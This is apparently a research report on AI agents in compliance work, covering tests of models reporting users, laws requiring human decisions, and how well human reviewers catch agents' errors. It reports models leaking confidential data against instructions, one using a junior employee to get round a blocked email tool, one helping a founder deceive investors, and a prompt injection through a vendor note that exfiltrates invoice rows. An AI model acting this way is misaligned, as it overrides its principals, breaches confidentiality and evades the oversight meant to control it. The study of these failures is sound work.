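Tests of 2026 models give very different reporting rates, partly because they count different things. For *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026) invented 330 workplace scenarios. Each contains five documents with evidence of an issue, five ordinary ones, and a list of contacts that includes compliance staff, government agencies and journalists. In one, managers at a battery company discuss how to avoid the word "fire" in a message about products that have burned customers. Others involve only private matters, such as an employee's plan to change jobs.

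Six of the ten models reported the user to somebody without explicit instructions to. Several did this in roughly 3% to 30% of cases. The researchers then rewrote the agent's standing instructions to encourage reporting, and after a few rounds nearly all the models reported in more than 75% of cases. In several runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred that the employer was spying on its staff and emailed outside regulators about the employer instead.

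Jeong and colleagues count a message to the company's own compliance team as a report, though many workplaces would welcome such a message. The contact list also makes reporting unusually easy. Their figures show that a company can make an ordinary assistant report people by changing its instructions, but they are weaker evidence of how often a model would write to the police on its own.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates with a stricter test. The researchers placed models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The model could raise the problem internally, but the leadership told it to drop the matter. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times for each of 13 models and counted a run only if the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission.

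Claude Opus 4.7 made a disclosure in three runs. Six other models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, did so once each, and the remaining six never did. The total was nine disclosures in 260 runs, or about 3.5%. Twenty runs per model are too few to rank the models, since even a model with no disclosures could have a true rate of up to about 16%. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes several of the tested models. The team also refined the scenario mainly against particular models, which may have raised those models' rates.

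Limiting the agent's tools stopped only part of the behaviour. In one simulated run, the system blocked Claude Opus 4.5 from emailing outside auditors. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, played by another AI model, and told her that a person could post in a channel closed to AI assistants. It warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, but it also helped her word a question that wouldn't look like whistleblowing, which she posted. The run shows that an agent without the send tool can still act through a person.

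In the same study, GPT-5.5 behaved unpredictably from one run to the next. It worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had moved $35,000 to his own account. In one run, it helped him mislead his investors and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it refused to send them the false figure. In a third, it sent the notice, but after finding stronger evidence it told the company's lawyer and warned the investors, even though the founder had ordered it to stop. A bank or company couldn't rely on such a model either to report fraud or to keep its client's information private.

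### Should an agent be able to report wrongdoing?

If the battery company were real, more customers could get burned while its managers decided what to say. An agent that has read all the files may have more information about the danger than any single employee, and reporting it wouldn't put the agent's career at risk. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should be able to report the organisations that make or deploy them. They point out that users usually can't see what a company does with their data. A website's consent software, for instance, could raise an alarm if the site collected data after a visitor had refused.

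Slavkovik and colleagues propose an agent far more restricted than one that emails the FBI. It may use only authorised channels. It normally reports to the company's compliance staff first, and may go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. Someone also has to check whether reliable evidence contradicts the claim. To avoid "random snitching", they don't count reports about the agent's user as whistleblowing and treat them as exceptions to confidentiality.

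The evidence check would stop the report about clean water, because the water was safe according to the files. It would not stop an error like the one about the invented supplier, because nothing in the agent's records contradicted the accusation. It is also unclear who would be liable for a wrongful report, and whether the EU whistleblower directive protects a developer who builds software to do the reporting.

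Anthropic argues against current models reporting people because of privacy concerns and because the models often know little about the situation. They may see only selected or misleading facts, and may misunderstand those. Someone could exploit this by planting documents that make a rival look guilty. If a bank's agent wrote to a newspaper to expose a customer's suspected crime, it might illegally reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR).

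Two leading developers also oppose such reporting in the rules for their models. OpenAI prohibits its models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", as Lynch and colleagues report, and tells them to refuse to help with wrongdoing. Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue before it considers anything more drastic.

On present evidence, the case against letting agents contact the authorities unasked is stronger than the case for it. An agent that tells a responsible person what it has found provides most of the benefit, and a mistake can still stay inside the company. But if the company's leaders are hiding the danger, an internal report may achieve nothing, and the public then depends on an employee willing to speak.

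### More than 100 messages about a Facebook page

In a case reported in November 2026, Joe Thomas, who sells epoxy countertops in South Carolina, used an AI agent with wide access to his business to make and publish promotional videos. The agent, called Baby Mia, runs on Meta's Muse platform. Thomas says Meta's systems mistook it for a possible hacker and suspended his company's Facebook pages for about a week. He relied on Facebook advertising and says he lost at least $25,000 in work.

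Thomas says Baby Mia then sent more than 100 communications on his behalf, and that he sent very few, if any, himself. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000*, the agent complained to the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, and contacted the FBI, California's attorney general, politicians, lawyers and journalists. It also helped him sue Meta for $75,000. etailment's *Metas KI-Agent Baby Mia verklagt Meta auf 75.000 Dollar* (2026) also reports a fax to Donald Trump's office. Both outlets rely on an article by the technology site 404 Media, whose reporter the agent also contacted. The number of messages and the agent's independence remain Thomas's claims, and no court has decided whether Meta owes him anything.

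Thomas is pleased with what the agent did. The agencies have less reason to be, because each complaint takes an official's time and the sender no longer has to spend any. If thousands of agents reacted to a suspended account this way, the officials reading the complaints would have the same problem as the investigators in New Mexico.

Thomas got his pages back after Senator Tim Scott's office became involved and a Meta representative contacted Thomas. The senator's office needed permission to use Thomas's data, and etailment reports that Thomas himself agreed to a privacy release. The form named Baby Mia as a person to keep informed.

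## Where does the law require a person to decide?

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States forbids AI agents from acting without human review. The rules that require human involvement cover particular decisions, nearly all about individuals, and two important European rules of this kind don't apply yet. A company can't avoid its duties by arguing that its agent acted independently. In October 2026 the UK's data regulator warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when AI acts autonomously, as Hodge reported in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (2026).

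### The European ban on fully automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, Article 22 prohibits, in principle, decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Suppose the hypothetical café owner banked in France. An agent that closed her account would affect her that seriously, because she could no longer pay her staff, but one that only ranked her alert as urgent would not yet have done so.

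The ban does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. European regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a bank that could have had an analyst review the closure would struggle to rely on the contract exception. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The first human review may therefore happen only when the customer asks for it, after the harm has begun.

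Automating a decision doesn't remove the duty to explain it. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a company €492,000 after algorithms rejected people without human oversight and the company failed to give them adequate reasons, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025).

The GDPR protects people, not companies. Closing the café owner's business account is a decision about her if she trades in her own name. If the account belongs to a limited company, Article 22 generally does not protect the company, even though she would lose the same income.

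### When a score is the decision

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having software do the evaluation and a person take the formal last step. The EU's highest court dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A loan applicant, OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information, and asked how the agency had calculated its score. SCHUFA replied that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

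The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports the judges' reasoning that companies could circumvent Article 22 if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would then be entitled to an explanation only from the bank, which didn't have one, and not from the agency that did. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

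A vendor whose agent rates bank customers for money-laundering risk could be in SCHUFA's position. If its clients nearly always close accounts with the highest risk rating, the vendor may be making the decision and would need its own exception. However, the ruling sets no percentage for "strongly", and it concerned a score that one company passed to another. When the agent and the analyst both work for the same bank, the bank already has the explanation, and any dispute is more likely to be about whether the analyst really decides. Her rate of agreement alone can't settle that, since she could accept 98 of 100 proposals after checking them and finding them right, or without opening the files.

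### Uber's suspended drivers

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

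The regulator's treatment of temporary deactivations matters most for compliance teams. A suspended driver can't earn anything through Uber, even if the company regards the suspension as a precaution while it investigates. The Dutch authority found that these suspensions, too, significantly affected drivers and involved what the French regulator, CNIL, called a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). On that reasoning, an agent that froze the café owner's account "pending review" would already have taken the decision.

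Uber has appealed, so the reasoning may be overturned. The company told Reuters that it strongly disagreed and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a stricter rule for such workers. A human being must take any decision that restricts, suspends or ends a platform worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and they were still doing so in August, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

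### Bank customers from July 2027

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (2024/1624) has the most specific requirement for human involvement in bank compliance. Banks don't have to meet it yet, because the regulation entered into force in July 2024 but generally applies only from 10 July 2027 (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2024/1624*, 2024).

The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lets banks and other covered businesses make decisions that result from automated processes or involve AI systems, on certain conditions. It requires "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that decisions are accurate and appropriate when a bank accepts or refuses a customer, maintains or ends the relationship, carries out or refuses a one-off transaction outside such a relationship, or increases or reduces its checks on a customer. Because the article also covers processes in which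 AI plays only a part, a bank can't avoid it by giving an analyst a token role.

Closing an alert is not on the list, so an agent could probably close the café owner's alert alone, even though a person would have to intervene before the bank subjected her to stricter checks. A regulator could argue that every closure is implicitly a decision to maintain the relationship, but then a person would have to review every harmless alert, which would leave little of the permission to automate. Holding back one payment from an existing account isn't clearly covered either, although the GDPR may apply if the effect on the customer is serious enough.

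The same article allows automated systems to process only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's rules on customer checks. OnePay's agent searches the open web during an investigation. A European bank whose agent did the same would have to show that those rules covered the search.

Customers may obtain an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion to the authorities. The exception protects investigations, but it also prevents customers from challenging a decision where they are least likely to discover a mistake. Such reports are also not among the decisions that need human intervention under Article 76.

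### The AI Act's oversight duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

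Neither article generally requires anyone to approve each decision before it takes effect. But for certain systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Most compliance agents probably fall outside these duties. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. It doesn't list banks' money-laundering checks or supplier management. It does list systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. That seems to describe Robodebt, but Robodebt itself might not qualify, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. An AI agent doing the same work would be much more likely to qualify.

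The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until these duties apply, a European company must look mainly to the GDPR to find out whether a person has to decide.

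### Britain allows more automation

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with four new articles. They cover decisions that are based on personal data, have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and are made without meaningful human involvement. A company may now generally leave these decisions to software, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

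Two restrictions remain. Software may not decide alone based on especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, unless the person has explicitly consented or another narrow condition is met. It also may not decide alone if the company relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of a set of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

Those purposes include detecting and preventing crime, so the second restriction could affect a bank's fraud team. If the bank relies on that legal basis, its agent can't freeze an individual's account on its own when the freeze counts as a significant decision. If the bank can properly rely on a different basis, such as a legal obligation or an ordinary legitimate interest, this restriction doesn't apply.

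The UK regulator published draft guidance on these rules in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. A system that only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision in this sense. An agent is therefore more likely than a fixed rule to fall within the law, because it evaluates the case.

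The ICO put its draft guidance out for consultation, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026)). On 30 September, a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions (*Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026)). A bank can use the draft to plan its reviews, but the final wording may differ.

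The Act's rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies deal with secrecy more carefully than Article 76 does. These bodies may withhold the usual safeguards if they would obstruct an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect doesn't have to know about the decision or ask for the review. Lawmakers could require a similar review when a bank's agent prepares a report that the customer may never see.

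### What makes involvement meaningful

The same British Act applies a weaker test to the intelligence services. For them, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Providing an "approve" button would probably be enough to avoid that classification, whereas other organisations need a person who actually uses the opportunity.

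The person who decides needs authority to change the outcome. The officers in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework lacked it, because recording a failure triggered the cancellation. Formal authority may also not be enough. An analyst who has to justify every proposal she rejects, but none that she accepts, has a strong reason to agree with the agent. ICO guidance warned years ago that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation, and the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft on the subject also calls for reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

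Under the British draft, a reviewer should also take into account the data and factors behind the decision, and should have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. An analyst who sees only the agent's summary of the café owner's payments can't tell whether the agent skipped part of the owner's history. The analyst may also need permission to ask the owner about the van, which the bank's records don't mention.

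The review has to happen before the company applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Starling's 17-second process would fail this test if the agent's decision took effect at once and significantly affected a customer. The reviewer must also have enough time for each case. The British draft sets no minimum, but an analyst who receives 300 proposed account closures in a working day of seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. If it takes ten minutes to read an account history, she can't weigh the relevant data in that time.

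Under the draft, checking a sample of decisions isn't adequate human involvement, because the decisions outside the sample get none. If a bank reviewed 2% of its agent's account closures, the other 98% would still be fully automated. Designing the system doesn't count either, because the designer finishes long before the system processes any particular person's case. In the draft's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The regulator also wants the organisation to record what the reviewer did.

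*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* goes further, proposing criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and even moral character. A company can test the first two, but it is hard to see how an auditor would measure moral character. All of these standards describe the conditions for a good review, so a company could meet every one and still not know how many wrong decisions its reviewers stop.

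### American guidance that leaves agents out

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22. Banks have instead looked to guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on faulty models. On 17 April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced most of SR 11-7, their guidance since 2011, with SR 26-2. They also retired a 2021 statement on applying model risk principles to anti-money-laundering systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

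A footnote in the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also leaves out most fixed rules, because it defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

The guidance therefore covers only part of an ordinary alert workflow. It applies to a statistical model that gives the café owner's payments a risk score, so a bank that followed it would compare the scores with real outcomes and have independent experts challenge the model. It does not apply to the agent that reads the score and closes the alert, even though the agent has more influence on what happens next.

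The footnote that excludes AI agents also tells banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need, and supervisors can still act against legal violations and unsafe practices. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies also plan to ask the public for information about generative and agentic AI. This is an early step, so binding rules are probably some way off.

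KPMG's earlier claim that regulators won't accept AI as the final actor on a case therefore goes further than these texts. The rule on suspicious activity reports (SARs) makes the bank responsible for filing, and banks must appoint an individual to run their anti-money-laundering compliance. Neither requirement expressly requires a person to make each filing decision. Examiners may still expect it, and a bank that let an agent decide alone would have to defend that choice without a rule that clearly allowed it.

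FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, identified AI agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person involved, but the report creates no new duties.

California has gone further than the federal agencies. Its privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that let technology replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about consumers. These businesses must comply from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. These requirements closely resemble the British ones. However, California's privacy law largely exempts data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law. In September 2026 the state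 also adopted a law against relying on AI alone to dismiss workers, but it wouldn't help a bank's customer or a supplier.

### Three actions under these rules

The table applies the main rules to three actions by an agent. The supplier in the last column is a company.

| Rule | Status in autumn 2026 | Closing an alert | Ending an individual's account | Sending a supplier a default notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
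| GDPR Article 22 | Applies | No person required | Person required unless an exception applies | No person required |
| EU anti-money-laundering regulation, Article 76 | Applies from July 2027 | Probably no person required | Person required | Not covered |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from December 2027 to Annex III systems | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Apply | No person required | Usually only if the customer asks | No person required |
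| US guidance SR 26-2 | Applies, but excludes agents | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Almost no law requires a person to decide whether to close an alert. The law generally requires a person to decide when the decision could hurt somebody, and closing an alert leaves the customer's position unchanged. Penalties for missed money laundering don't require anyone to read the alert before an AI agent closes it.

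British law involves a person once somebody at the bank reports a suspicion internally. The bank must appoint a nominated officer, who has to consider such reports in light of the available information and determine whether there are grounds for suspicion. An agent can prepare the file for that officer but can't easily take over the judgement. But if the agent closes the alert before any employee becomes suspicious, the officer may never receive a report.

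British and EU rules on closing accounts now differ. A British bank can often let an agent close an individual's account and offer human intervention afterwards. Under the GDPR, an EU bank must generally involve a person before closing an account, unless an exception applies, and from July 2027 it will also need meaningful human intervention under Article 76. That article refers to a "customer" without limiting the word to individuals, so it may protect the café owner even if her account belongs to a limited company. A bank could argue otherwise because the article's title refers to personal data, but a company's file normally contains personal data about its owners and directors.

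The supplier has the least protection. It isn't an individual, a bank customer or a worker, so none of the five rules requires anyone to read the notice of default before the agent sends it. If the supplier were a self-employed electrician, the GDPR or UK GDPR might apply, because the notice would concern an identifiable person and could cost him an important contract. The sender might argue that a mistaken notice has no legal effect and that the real decision is the later one to end the contract. No court appears to have settled that point for notices written by AI agents.

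Where the law doesn't require a person to decide, a supplier with enough bargaining power can put that requirement in its contract. The contract could make a notice of default effective only if a named manager has reviewed the supplier's latest documents and signed the notice. An email that an agent sent on its own would then not start the ten-day deadline, even if the insurance had lapsed.

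## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

A contract can require a manager to sign every notice of default, but her signature protects the hypothetical supplier only if she spots the error in the notice. The agent shows her a polished draft, the insurance clause and a database entry with the old expiry date, which are all consistent with one another. The renewed certificate is in an unread email. She has forty more drafts to review and the last few hundred were fine, so she may not look for it.

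A human reviewer's catch rate is the share of the agent's wrong proposals that they stop. Companies that say they use human review, such as OnePay, seldom publish this figure.

### Why people approve mistakes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that automation bias, or trusting a machine's suggestions too readily, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag. A manager who approves each notice before it goes out can prevent only the first kind of mistake. If another supplier's insurance really has lapsed and the agent closes the alert, the manager gets no draft to review.

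The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Rejecting the notice also takes extra work, because the manager has to search the inbox to find a good reason, whereas she can approve it with one click.

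Repetition and rare errors make this worse. If the agent makes a mistake in one of every hundred drafts, a manager who approves all of them unread will be right 99% of the time, and she will keep learning from experience that checking is a waste of effort. Time pressure probably adds to the problem, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier results conflict and that the effect may depend on the task.

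### The early sceptics

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that called for a person to oversee individual decisions. He concluded that most research showed people couldn't reliably provide this oversight. He also argued that the policies did harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency could adopt faulty software because a person would check it, then blame that person when something went wrong. Much of his discussion concerned tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants, so it doesn't settle how well people check an AI agent's drafts.

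In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case at Cigna, a large US health insurer. Cigna's software checked whether each test or treatment was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that company doctors then signed off on denying the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours at that speed.

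Cigna denied coverage to Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. One Cigna doctor signed the denial letter, and a second rejected his appeal. He won only after an outside reviewer examined his medical record, seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial, so counting successful appeals would have revealed few of the errors.

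Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that a federal judge let part of a lawsuit over the system proceed in March 2025. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their joint stipulation in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), so no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

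Reviewers who do open the file can still have too little time. A later report by the same two outlets, reposted by the doctors' organisation PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance. Some doctors complained to a colleague that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

### What developers approve

The best recent figures come from programming. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the share at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.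 But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

Anthropic also measured a catch rate directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did not run the dangerous command.

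Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so this decline compares different people and could partly reflect differences between them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, which is consistent with the decline.

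The 13.6% figure may not hold in general. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of the prompts. That check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the software let through, so adding their review to the software's would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. People might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts, so combining the two in practice could stop more. But human review adds little if it mainly stops errors that software has already caught. An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

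High approval rates can have causes other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests habit, fatigue and the need to keep moving. These could also explain part of the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users, which Anthropic interpreted as a shift to another way of supervising. Poor prompts also contribute. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports fell into both groups. These reports can't provide a catch rate because they leave out incidents that reviewers prevented.

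Compliance analysts should be better placed than developers to review an agent's actions carefully. A developer gets dozens or hundreds of prompts a day while trying to finish something else. For an analyst, checking cases is the job, and she may have to approve only one action per case. But errors in compliance work can be harder to spot. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were visible in the prompt, whereas the supplier's notice looks correct until someone finds the certificate.

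A notice also reaches someone outside the team, and at least one developer supervises that kind of work more closely. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude Code work without prompts on all his own code, but when it reviews other people's code on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

### When every step looks harmless

An approval prompt normally shows only the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers can miss as a result. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the sending tool and the recipient,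 and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the user's instruction.

A bank could have the same problem. Suppose its agent drafts a suspicious activity report about the invented café owner and later reuses a paragraph from it in a letter asking for her invoices. An analyst who sees only "send document request to customer" would have no reason to object, but the letter could reveal the report to her.

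Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the longest had 12 steps.

| Screen | What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests stopped, of 120 | Harmless requests approved, of 120 | Median time |
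| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 54 (45%) | 110 (92%) | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | Also the precise details, such as file and recipient | 68 (57%) | 108 (90%) | 23 seconds |
| Full log | Also the user's original instruction and every earlier step in order | 81 (68%) | 105 (88%) | 39 seconds |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, with the combined effect in one statement | 91 (76%) | 103 (86%) | 33 seconds |

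In the invoice example, the consequence screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The screen did not label this a violation. The reviewer had to compare this description with the user's instruction, shown above it, and could open the logged events the description was based on.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising that information around the consequence may also help, but this is less certain. Reviewers with the consequence screen let through ten fewer harmful requests than those with the log. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more, so there may be no real effect. Reviewers with the consequence screen answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly,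 compared with 77% for those with the log. Volunteers rated both detailed screens as much more effort than the conventional prompt.

The consequence screen did not help reviewers catch harms that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers let through 7 of 30 such requests with either detailed screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The volunteers were not professional reviewers. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they assumed that the statement on the screen was true. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitoring software that produces these statements detected 107 of 120 violations. It found fewer when its record of the agent's steps was incomplete. A confident statement based on an incomplete record could mislead a reviewer more than the log alone would.

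Nor would the screen necessarily save the invented supplier. It can combine only what the agent did, and the agent never opened the email.

Half of the requests in this study were harmful, a far higher share than in normal work. Suppose a company's agent drafts 1,000 notices, 20 of them wrong, and its reviewers perform like the volunteers with the consequence screen. The reviewers would stop about 15 of the wrong notices, but also about 139 correct ones. In practice, reviewers who rarely see a wrong notice would probably approve more of everything, including the mistakes. Anthropic's testers, who each saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, stopped 14% of those commands, while the volunteers with a conventional prompt stopped 45% of harmful requests. The tasks and people differed too much for a strict comparison, but one would expect such a gap if people are less alert when errors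 are rare.

### Tests of professional reviewers

Few experiments have tested professionals who do this work, and those experiments are small. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) had three professional fraud analysts judge 1,300 real transactions that a fraud detection model had found hard to classify. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) also worked with three analysts, showing them the transaction data alone, with the model's score, or with both the score and an explanation. They caught a similar share of the fraud with the data alone as with the score added. Three people are too few to represent a profession. The experiments also measured how well analysts recognised fraud, not how often they would stop an agent that had reached the wrong conclusion.

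The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible practice. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten experts accepted deliberately misleading reports on cyber threats as often as authentic ones.

Without measurements, planners have to assume a catch rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food benefits and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. If they corrected only 60%, reviewing only the flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in cases the AI didn't flag, would raise that number to 24.

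### How to measure a catch rate

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing proposals with known errors into their normal queue and counting how many they stop. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) call this habituation testing in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. In their proposal, the system blocks every test action before it takes effect, so a planted notice can't reach a real supplier even if a reviewer approves it.

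The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers rather than people, planted a single wrong figure in financial briefs, such as one from an old reporting period, one from another company, or one with two digits swapped. For supplier notices, a company could plant an expired certificate that the supplier has since replaced, a certificate from a firm with a similar name, or a clause from an earlier version of the contract. The correct document must be somewhere a careful reviewer could find it. If it is in the inbox but not the case file, the test also shows whether reviewers look beyond what the agent gives them.

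Suppose the company plants 50 errors and the reviewers stop 30. The estimated catch rate is 30/50, or 60%. With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives the 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

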